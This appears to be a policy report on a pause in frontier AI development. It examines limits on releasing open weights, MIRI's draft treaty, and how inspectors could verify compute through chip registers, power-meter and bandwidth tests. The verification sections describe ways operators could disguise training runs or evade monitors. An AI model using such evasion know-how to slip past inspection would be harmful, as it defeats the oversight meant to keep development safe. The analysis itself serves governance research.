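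A ban on open-weight releases above a capability threshold would still allow small models to be released. Özcan and colleagues raise the possibility that some future models will be too dangerous for any form of open release. Amodei's November 2026 plan would let the government block the deployment of particular models at capability thresholds, which could amount to such a ban if "deployment" included publishing weights.

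A capability limit for releases is difficult to set because other people can improve a model after it is published. Suppose a rule had forbidden the publication of any model that scored above 55 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Moonshot could have lawfully published Kimi K2.5, which scored below that in both Moonshot's and Cursor's tests. Cursor then trained the model further and raised its score to 61.7 per cent. Testers would therefore need to remove a model's safeguards, fine-tune it themselves and measure the result, and the limit would need a margin for any improvements they missed.

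Leaving each company to set its own limits does not work well, because one company's caution achieves little if another publishes a similar model. In 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues contrast this with DeepSeek, which had published the weights of an updated R1 that did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Such benchmarks do not measure weapons risk directly, so the two companies may not have disagreed about the same danger.

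Under a fixed delay, a company could offer a model to customers at once but would have to wait, say, 12 months before publishing its weights. It could use that time to see how people misused the hosted version and reconsider the release. The main pause proposals don't include this rule either. The closest existing measure is a June 2026 executive order that provides for government access to some models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the arrangement is voluntary and that the government cannot approve or block a launch.

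A required delay on releasing weights could expire during a pause. Suppose the delay is 12 months and a company finishes a frontier model the day before a two-year pause begins. Halfway through the pause, the company could publish the weights. Anyone could then have a model close to the frontier, because the pause would have largely stopped the frontier from advancing. To prevent this, the rule would have to exclude the pause from the 12 months.

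Testing before release has the most support. In Amodei's July statement, Anthropic called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. The industry proposals that Amodei welcomed would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He added that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would need to take part.

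MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, argues that Chinese models should face the same mandatory safety testing as any others. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, likewise rejects both banning advanced Chinese models and ignoring their risks. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but says there is no reason to exempt their developers from duties to reduce risk. The European Union's voluntary code of practice already advises developers of open and closed general-purpose models to take core safety measures before release. It relies especially heavily on these pre-release measures for open-weight models, because monitoring them after release is so difficult.

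How strict such a rule would be depends on what happens when a model fails the tests. If failure blocks publication, the rule amounts to a ban on publishing models above a capability line, with test results used to determine which models are above it. If the developer only has to report the result, it can still publish a dangerous model after doing so. A fair test would also have to treat hosted and open-weight models differently. Testers can give a hosted model some credit for its filters and account checks, but they should assume that someone will remove the safeguards from published weights.

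A ban on the domestic use of foreign models would be mild for their developers but could be severe for their users. The House committees investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. A ban covering such derivatives would take Composer 2 off the American market, but anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.5 would still have it.

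Amodei opposes this kind of ban for that reason. People who plan cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a rule for businesses would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told CNBC, in remarks quoted by Slashdot, that the government could stop its agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, but that banning the models altogether was "ultimately impossible". As part of a pause, a domestic-use ban might reduce foreign developers' income and influence, but it would not stop them from publishing models.

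### Why the MIRI draft restricts modification instead

The MIRI draft treaty, the strictest of the main pause proposals, has no separate article on releasing weights. Its four main parts cover governance, chips, research and enforcement. The draft restricts large modifications instead because Scher and colleagues think nobody can stop people from using the strong models that are already public.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with a trillion weights, about the size of Kimi K2.5, needs roughly 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each weight takes up one byte. The largest cluster that the draft would allow outside monitored facilities, sixteen H100 chips, has 1,280 gigabytes, so it could run such a model, though slowly if it served many users at once. The same cluster would need about ten weeks at full speed to do 10²³ FLOP of further training, the draft's limit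 for existing models. Inspectors who keep track of larger clusters can prevent most heavy retraining, but they would have to search offices and homes to stop people from running models.

This choice is reasonable only if the models already in circulation are not catastrophically dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues accept that condition. If developers had already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm through inference alone, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures. They give this as a reason to stop early.

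Open-weight models have become considerably more dangerous since the draft appeared. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits without human help. Its ability was comparable to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. This is still far from the superintelligence the draft is meant to prevent, but it weakens the case for leaving open-weight releases unrestricted.

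MIRI's argument also covers only weights that are already public. It does not justify letting companies publish the closed models they hold when the agreement takes effect. The FLOP limits would not stop such a release. The treaty's general ban on activities that materially advance towards superintelligence might apply, but a company could argue that publishing an old model is not such an activity.

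An additional article could forbid publishing the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP before the agreement. This would be consistent with the draft treaty, which would forbid anyone from training a replacement at that scale. It would also affect few organisations, because at most about 100 models exceeded that threshold in mid-2025 and some were already open. Developers could still be allowed to publish new models below the limit, since the draft assumes they are safe.

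### The dispute of July 2026

People began to argue publicly about possible American restrictions after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the American frontier at much lower cost. By mid-July, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, had called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in a widely shared response, arguing that they discourage investment in frontier development. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argued in reply on 23 July that this misunderstood how markets create value.

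Ball meant the remark as a criticism, but supporters of a pause might see it as a point in favour of open weights. If free models make investors less willing to pay for the next frontier model, a release halt without a limit on training could speed up frontier development. Nobody has measured this effect. The effect would matter much less under a pause that stopped frontier training, because the investment could not buy a larger training run.

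On 20 July, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting foreign open models. PPC Land summarises four attempts. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List. Two security offices considered issuing a warning about Chinese labs. The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Commerce circulated draft rules based on its powers over supply chains.

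Officials who worried about stifling innovation had stopped all four. By July some of those officials had left, and Kimi's success had strengthened the other side. One source described the new approach as slower and more durable than an outright ban. It would rely on rules for government purchases, threats of Entity List action and public pressure.

The open-weights letter, published on 24 July, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and argued that these models benefit competition and safety. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. Fortune (2026) noted the awkward coincidence that Xi Jinping was making a similar case for openness at the same time.

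Press reports give different numbers of signatories because the list grew quickly. The letter launched with 25, none of which sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. PPC Land counted 77 in its report on Anthropic's reply of 27 July, Willison counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 on 3 August.

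OpenAI's signature was a little surprising. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had described the two companies as aligned in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. It also noted that companies with closed models stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. Trump adviser David Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

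Anthropic, the only frontier lab that had not signed the letter, published a statement by Amodei on 27 July. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

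This position is consistent, but it is closer to a ban than the wording suggests. A mandatory test is useful mainly if some models can fail it, and a model that fails for reasons its developer cannot fix would presumably have to stay closed. The statement does not say who would have the power to keep it closed. Anthropic rejects a ban on open-weight models as a category, but its proposal could still prevent particular releases.

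### Decisions since July

On 4 August the White House presented AI companies with a plan for reviewing frontier models before release, which excluded open-weight models made by American companies. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the review is voluntary and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the review covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, probably including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Open models might face review later if their capabilities advanced sharply.

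Exempting open models from the White House's AI vetting plan makes some sense if American open models are much weaker than closed ones. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the exempt models as lower-cost. But if the capabilities are equal, a review before release is more valuable for an open model. A company can withdraw a closed model if someone discovers a problem a week after release, but it can't recall published weights, so the review is the last chance to act. Waiting until an open model has shown a breakthrough could mean acting only after its weights are public.

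*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by 13 October the framework was still unpublished and its coverage unclear. The government had also not taken Entity List action over distillation by then, and such action would not directly prevent releases. Zhipu was already on the list when it published the model that worried the House committees.

Congress has concentrated on government use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would make federal agencies remove covered Chinese models from their existing systems, as Zhou notes. It has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The Senate's defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models from ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Neither had become law by mid-October, and neither would restrict what developers may publish.

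In November the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). This may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does not affect the publication of finished ones. The House report followed on 20 November. Its five headings of recommendations include building an American alternative, learning which models are in use and penalizing illicit distillation. A release halt is not among them.

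American developers have continued to publish weights. Reflection AI, a start-up backed by Nvidia, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. It has 501 billion weights and is designed for coding and agentic tasks.

Restrictions on releases could come from China first. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable. The House committees also cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. A Chinese restriction would probably serve commercial and strategic aims more than safety, and Chinese companies could continue training. It would still remove one of the main objections to an American halt, that Chinese developers would take over. An article in Just Security, for example, argues that shutting down American open-weight development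 would shift the spread of open AI towards Chinese models.

### Access in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025), Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a middle option between full release and none. They would give more people access to a model as the evidence for its safety improved.

Most models would remain open to everyone, and nobody would have to withdraw those already published. A frontier model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose identity and credentials the developer had checked. Medical research already has similar arrangements, such as UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to health data and requires them to protect it. Other users could work with a model in a sandbox, an isolated system that lets them run experiments without getting the weights. Some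 models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

Developers would have to justify a release with evidence, possibly in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system meets a defined standard. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry. International technical standards would be better in principle, but the bodies that write them are slow. The scheme gives no numerical thresholds, so the rule itself still has to be written.

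The tier for approved researchers is the weakest part because they still receive complete copies of the weights, and one careless or dishonest recipient is enough to make the weights public. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights online. A hospital database can leak in the same way, but it would not let strangers carry out cyberattacks, as a leaked model could. A sandbox avoids the problem because the weights never leave the developer's control, although it may be too limiting for researchers who want to study or change every part of a model.

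If a pause banned public releases of models above a capability threshold, the tiers could soften the ban by letting academics continue to study those models in sandboxes. Özcan and colleagues also suggest that developers who value openness should help people use existing open models instead of always publishing more powerful ones. This is close to a voluntary halt on releasing the most capable models, though they do not call it one.

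### Removing dangerous material before release

A developer could also try to make a model safe enough to publish by ensuring that it lacks dangerous knowledge. The simplest method is to leave that knowledge out of the training data, so that later fine-tuning has no hidden ability to uncover.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

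The share of tasks that the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the new model still gained 48 points over its predecessor, instead of the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and published a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. These figures come from a single test, so they are only a rough measure of the removal's effect.

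The likely explanation is that hacking relies mostly on general skills. To break into a system, a model has to read code, notice mistakes, write programs and keep trying when something fails. It learns all of this from ordinary programming data, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the model for its customers. Removing data may work better in subjects where the danger comes from particular facts or procedures, as in parts of biology. Even there, stronger general reasoning could help a model work out some of what is missing.

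People who download the weights can also put the missing material back. Under MIRI's reporting threshold, they could train a model that uses 32 billion weights per token on about 52 billion more tokens without notifying anyone. A collection of texts about cyberattacks could be far smaller than that. A user might not need to train the model, since they could put the material in its prompt or give the model a search tool to find it.

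Researchers are looking for more durable methods. Machine unlearning is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model, while tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards harder to remove. Özcan and colleagues consider both promising but immature, and question whether unlearning can withstand deliberate retraining. In the statement, Amodei mentioned work by Anthropic and the research company AE Studio on modular training strategies, which may also make open models safer.

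A regulator could test any of these methods before allowing a release. Testers would fine-tune the model on the material its developer had removed and measure how much training it takes to restore the lost ability. If a few hours on one chip were enough, the removal would offer little protection. Moonshot's schedule for Kimi K3.1 Pro left some time for such a test. Moonshot launched the model on 23 October but did not publish the weights until 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

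## Whether breaches could be detected and stopped

To check whether a country is keeping to a pause, inspectors have to find its AI chips and work out what they are being used for. MIRI adds that it helps to know what the AIs trained on those chips can do. Inspectors could probably do all of this for large training runs. Small runs leave much less evidence, and a release of weights is usually noticed only when it is too late to stop.

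### Finding and registering the chips

Under MIRI's draft treaty, each government has 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. The register lists their location, type and number, with serial numbers where available, and governments must update it every 90 days. Any transfer of chips needs 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical agency. A broken chip stays on the register until inspectors certify its destruction, because someone might repair it.

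Owners cannot avoid registration just by spreading chips across several machines. Scher and colleagues count machines as one cluster if they are located together, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job over a network.

Large clusters are hard to hide. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a few hundred thousand of them use as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect the power lines, the substations and the waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters of around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect that those below 100 could be quite difficult to find.

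The table combines their timetable with the time each cluster would need, at full speed, to reach the treaty's post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Target for registration | Time to reach the cap | Most useful evidence for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 17 minutes | Satellites, power use, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 2.8 hours | The same, plus monitoring of the black market |
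| 1,000 | Day 10 | 28 hours | Sales records, inspections, black market, whistleblowers |
| 100 | Day 100 | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, black market, whistleblowers |
| 16 | Year 2 | 73 days | Sales records, black market, whistleblowers |

The largest clusters are the easiest to find, but they can also be used to break the rules fastest. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, 100,000 chips would reach the cap in about 42 minutes, and an inspector who visited once a week could easily miss the breach. The draft therefore requires continuous on-site monitoring, and owners must switch off any chips that inspectors cannot monitor well enough.

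Chips that have already been smuggled are another weakness. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is enough for more than 6,000 clusters at the 16-chip limit. Sales records would show where these chips were first sold, but probably not where they are now.

A country that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection. If the treaty's Executive Council approves the request by consensus, the host government must let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Because approval requires consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. However, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that other states could presume that an uncooperative country has something to hide, as they do in nuclear inspections.

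### Telling training from inference

The treaty allows people to keep running existing models, so inspectors who find a cluster must work out whether it is being used for inference or training. One test measures how much data the machines exchange.

If inspectors allow only slow connections between servers, the servers can still answer customers but cannot efficiently train a large model together. In training, groups of chips work on different pieces of text at the same time, and after each step they must combine the changes they have calculated for the weights. For a model with 32 billion weights, at two bytes per change, that is 64 gigabytes, which would take about 20 seconds to send over a 25-gigabit-per-second link. The rest of the step may take only a second or so. In inference, a server receives a question and sends back an answer, both usually just a few kilobytes of text.

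The test works less well inside a server. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that both training and inference benefit from fast links between neighbouring chips. They also doubt that inspectors could rely on the size of a job, because a government that controls a whole data centre could disguise one large job as many small ones.

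Better algorithms could also weaken the test of bandwidth between servers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. MIRI's draft restricts research into such methods so that differences in bandwidth remain useful for the test.

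A second test is to measure a data centre's electricity use. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then slow down together to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference lacks this rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated both kinds of work to see whether they could be distinguished using readings from a meter outside the operator's control. When the operator did not try to hide training, five minutes of readings were enough to identify at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

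They also simulated eight ways an operator might disguise training. The most effective one hid it in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. These results are encouraging for a cheap device that inspectors could add to existing buildings. But the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a regular rhythm can also set off the alarm.

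The method looks for one dominant training run. In the simulations, even the compliant data centre had four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background, each using slightly more than 1 per cent of the power. Jobs of that size matter for an extended pause because, in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a job on 1,000 of them could reach MIRI's post-training cap in about three days.

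### Why reinforcement learning blurs the difference

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because much of it is inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) divides each step into generating attempts, scoring them, updating the weights and copying the new weights to the machines that generate the attempts. Of these, only the weight update resembles ordinary training.

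Writing a token takes two operations per weight and learning from it takes six, so writing is a quarter of the arithmetic if the model learns from every token it writes. But writing takes a larger share of the time, because chips work inefficiently when a model produces tokens one at a time. If chips reach 10 per cent of full speed while writing and 40 per cent while learning, writing takes 57 per cent of the time. That share rises to 84 per cent if the model learns from only one in four of the tokens it writes.

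The machines that write the attempts also need much less bandwidth than machines that train together. They send back text and receive new weights once per step, and a step can last many minutes. For most of that time, an inspector with a power meter and a network monitor would see readings very similar to those of a busy chatbot.

Some reinforcement learning needs so few chips that it would never enter the register. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model on 618 programming problems using one server with eight A100 chips. Those chips have the capacity of about 2.5 H100s, less than a sixth of the limit.

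A more direct test is to check whether the weights have changed. MIRI's draft lets inspectors rerun work that an operator has declared. If the operator claims to be running an old model, inspectors could run the same prompts on a trusted copy and compare the outputs. Small differences in how chips round numbers can change an output even when the weights are identical. Baker and colleagues describe ways to control for this, but the work is still at an early stage.

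Such a check would expose a secretly updated model, but not distillation, because an old model that writes training text for another model looks the same as one in normal use. Inspectors would have to find the later training run or trace where the text went to catch distillation.

### What is ready now

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts on how states could check each other's large AI projects. They divide the problem into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it complies with the rules, whether the declared data centres are doing anything else, and whether there are data centres that nobody has declared. A cheater needs only one weak point, so states would need good answers to all four.

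They describe six largely independent ways to get evidence:

| Source of evidence | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Most detailed view of the chips' work | Chips may be insecure, and states may distrust the supplier |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Could work with existing chips | Hard technical and security problems |
| Sensors for power and other physical signals | Could work with existing chips | Analysis needs further research and trusted computers |
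| Whistleblowers | Simple, with many precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with many precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Needs no permission from the other side | Other countries may not believe the findings |

The three methods that depend on people could provide some assurance with fairly little preparation. Baker and colleagues think cheaters will probably be able to get around the technical methods until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially.

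Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules on computations in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. The work would include special verification hardware for data centres and a shared facility that both sides had checked and trusted to run confidential tests.

The five-year estimate seems to conflict with MIRI's plan to start within months. Part of the difference is how much intrusion governments are expected to accept. MIRI would put foreign inspectors next to the chips and switch off any chips they could not check. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work without exposing it. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) presents confidentiality as the main attraction of the new tools. A sufficiently frightened government might accept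 MIRI's inspectors while engineers developed something less intrusive. In ordinary political conditions, the five-year estimate is more relevant.

Neither timetable applies to everything an extended pause would restrict. Baker and colleagues cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40 per cent of full speed perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 40 times MIRI's post-training cap. For smaller projects, Baker and colleagues expect sensors to be unreliable because the activity could fall within the margin of error. Whistleblowers would also help less, since very few people can know about a small project.

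### How the five kinds of breach compare

The estimates of how many people or organisations could commit each breach are rough, and they assume that a pause has just begun.

| Activity | Physical trace | Who could do it | Likely means of detection | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier pretraining | Thousands of chips for weeks or months; very high power use | Perhaps a few dozen companies and states | Satellites, chip register, power meters, staff | Usually, if inspectors reach the weights before anyone copies them |
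| Large post-training run | Hundreds or thousands of chips, often in a data centre that also serves customers | Perhaps a few hundred organisations | On-site monitoring, reruns of declared work, staff | Usually, on the same condition |
| Small fine-tune | One chip for minutes or hours | Very many people, wherever weights are public | Almost none, unless the user publishes or misuses the result | Only if every copy is known |
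| Distillation | Large numbers of requests to the teacher; often a small training run | Thousands of organisations | Customer records, purchases of transcripts, tests of the student | Partly; inspectors can delete a student, but saved answers may survive |
| Release of weights | A large public download | Anyone who holds the weights, including a thief | Anyone can notice it | No, once others have copies |

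Inspectors can find the data center used for an illegal pretraining run before the run finishes, and the developer has little reason to give away a model that was so expensive to train. A large post-training run is harder to notice because the company may have good reasons to run thousands of chips anyway. Continuous monitoring could still reveal it, especially if employees were willing to talk.

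No such system would work for a small fine-tune. The harmful example described earlier took about six minutes on one H100, which the user could have rented. Hugging Face alone had 8 million users by April 2025, and finding the few with harmful intentions would require surveillance of ordinary computers on a scale that even MIRI considers morally undesirable. The release of the original weights is a better place to intervene, because there are far fewer developers of powerful models than people who can adapt them.

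Distillation is easiest to detect when the teacher runs on its owner's servers, as Claude did in the 2026 campaigns. If the teacher has open weights, there are no central records of requests, so inspectors would have to get access to the student and recognise it by its abilities or its writing.

### How algorithmic progress moves the limit

Even perfect inspections would become less useful if developers learned to get more from the same amount of compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If a capability needs C₀ FLOP today and the need falls by a factor of r each year, it will fit under a limit C₁ after

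t = log(C₀ / C₁) / log(r)

years. At r = 3, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ after 2.1 years, since log(10) / log(3) is about 2.1. It would take 10²³ after 4.2 years. MIRI's general cap would then no longer prevent people from training today's 10²⁵-FLOP models from scratch, although its inspectors could still refuse to approve them.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed halved about every eight months. Their range was five to 14 months, which corresponds to annual factors of about 5.3 and 1.8.

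| Annual fall in compute needed | From 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ | From 10²⁵ to 10²³ | From 10²⁵ to 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 7.8 years | 11.8 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 5.3-fold | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 4.1 years |

Newer evidence is mixed. Microsoft's phi-4, released in December 2024, 21 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on GPQA with about a twenty-fifth of its estimated training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall roughly sixfold per year. But this is one unusually efficient model on one test, and phi-4 was trained partly on text written by GPT-4o, whose own training compute isn't counted. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given capability falls five- to tenfold each year, but that figure also includes cheaper chips, so it is not directly comparable.

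Other research suggests that algorithmic progress would be slower under a low cap. In the 2025 paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations on small models and found far smaller gains than the historical trend implied. Most of the gain came from the switch to transformers, the design behind current language models, and that gain grew with compute. Developers who could train only small models might therefore benefit much less from new algorithms than frontier companies have. Threefold is still a reasonable figure for planning, but a treaty should not depend on it.

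The clusters that inspectors need to find would also get smaller. At a threefold annual rate, a limit of 16 H100s today would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues propose restrictions on research to prevent this.

Another of their reasons is that progress can arrive suddenly. By the estimate they use, the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of progress at the average rate. A further reason is that researchers might find an entirely different way to build AI that needs few specialised chips. The restrictions would also cover the design of more efficient AI chips, but research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would continue.

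Verifying a research ban would mostly mean monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice when they change jobs. Inspectors could also place auditors in high-risk organisations. A large secret programme would probably attract attention, but a few people working on a new idea with ordinary computers might not. If AI systems take over more of the research, the number of people involved will become a poorer guide to how much is being done. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference too.

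Baker and colleagues doubt that states could enforce any fixed limit on compute or capability indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Restrictions on chip production and expensive experiments could allow more time for this, but would have drawbacks. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, so the research restrictions would have to work for much longer.

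### Enforcing a halt on releases

Chip inspectors cannot prevent someone from copying a file, so a release halt needs a different kind of enforcement. Someone with a one-gigabit internet connection could download a trillion-weight model of 1,000 gigabytes in just over two hours, so a court order the next morning would be too late to prevent the download.

Governments could do more before a release. They could require developers to keep powerful models in secure systems and to have several people approve any transfer of the weights. Inspectors could keep a record of who held copies. These measures would reduce deliberate releases and theft, but they would also considerably restrict the developer's own researchers.

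Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could limit the spread of released weights by removing the files and automatically recognising exact copies, though altered versions would be harder to identify. American law generally protects websites from civil suits over material their users post, but not from federal prosecution, so Congress could make it a crime to knowingly host prohibited weights. Users could still share the weights directly or through sites abroad, as they do with pirated films.

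Cloud companies would have more influence over large-scale use. Few people own the hardware to run a trillion-weight model for thousands of customers, so banning cloud companies from offering prohibited models would remove most of the legitimate market. The ban would have much less effect on a small group that needed only one copy.

Lawmakers could also make developers liable for harm that others do with their published weights. Fear of a large claim might discourage a rich company from taking a risk, and insurers might demand better tests. But victims would have to show that the harm would not have happened without the model, which could be hard if several similar models were available. Liability would hardly deter a developer with no assets, or one in a country that ignored the judgment.

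### Free speech and published code

In the United States, a release halt would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedents concern encryption. Scher and colleagues note that until 1996 the government treated encryption technology as a military item and controlled its export. Publishing a program on the internet could count as an export, because foreigners could download it.

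Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. A federal judge accepted that source code, the text programmers write, is speech. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement for official permission before publication. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so the full court could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the full court decided. The case therefore offers a strong argument against such licensing, but no binding decision from that court.

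Two later rulings gave governments more freedom to restrict code. In Junger v. Daley in 2000, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should also consider what the code can do. In Universal City Studios v. Corley in 2001, a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The order was lawful because it targeted the program's function rather than any idea it expressed.

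The encryption cases fit model weights awkwardly and did not settle how to treat them. Nobody can read a trillion weights and learn how they work, as a programmer can with source code. The government could argue that weights are closer to a machine than to a text. A developer could reply that researchers study weights and publish them as scientific results.

The form of the rule would probably affect the outcome of a court challenge. A ban on all releases, or a licence for every release, would look most like the system that Bernstein challenged. A narrow ban on models that had failed a test for dangerous abilities would be easier to defend, because it would concern what the models do. Even then, the government would need to have good evidence of danger and to offer a quick route to appeal.

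The nuclear precedent is even less settled. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. As Scher and colleagues point out, the Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether information about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment a private citizen creates it. The case also shows that winning in court achieves little once the information is public, which is equally true of model weights.

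### Whether the United States and China would be enough

A pause may not need every country to join at the start. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped and nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. The two governments could use that time, and their economic power, to bring in other countries.

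Control over chips would help the treaty's members. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. Members would stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use. Joining would therefore give a country access to hardware it might otherwise be unable to get.

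Detecting and stopping breaches depends on more than two governments. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cooperate, and Taiwan's disputed status makes its participation delicate. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear example, in which Taiwan accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's chip industry is growing, so it would need monitoring too.

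The draft allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against a country that tries to build superintelligence. Such threats might deter a small state, but a strike on a nuclear power could start a much larger war. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions, which suggests that a determined government will accept a lot of pressure.

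Chip controls are also much better at preventing training than at preventing the spread of weights. A non-member with no advanced chip industry could host a leaked model on an ordinary storage server. A coalition between the United States and China would help enforce a release halt mainly because most developers of the strongest models are in those two countries, so it could stop many releases at their source. If a model were released anyway, the coalition would need help from almost everyone else to limit the damage.

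The larger difficulty is that the two governments have not agreed to form such a coalition. Before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem. But the two sides held their first AI dialogue around the time of the summit, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) noted that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position.

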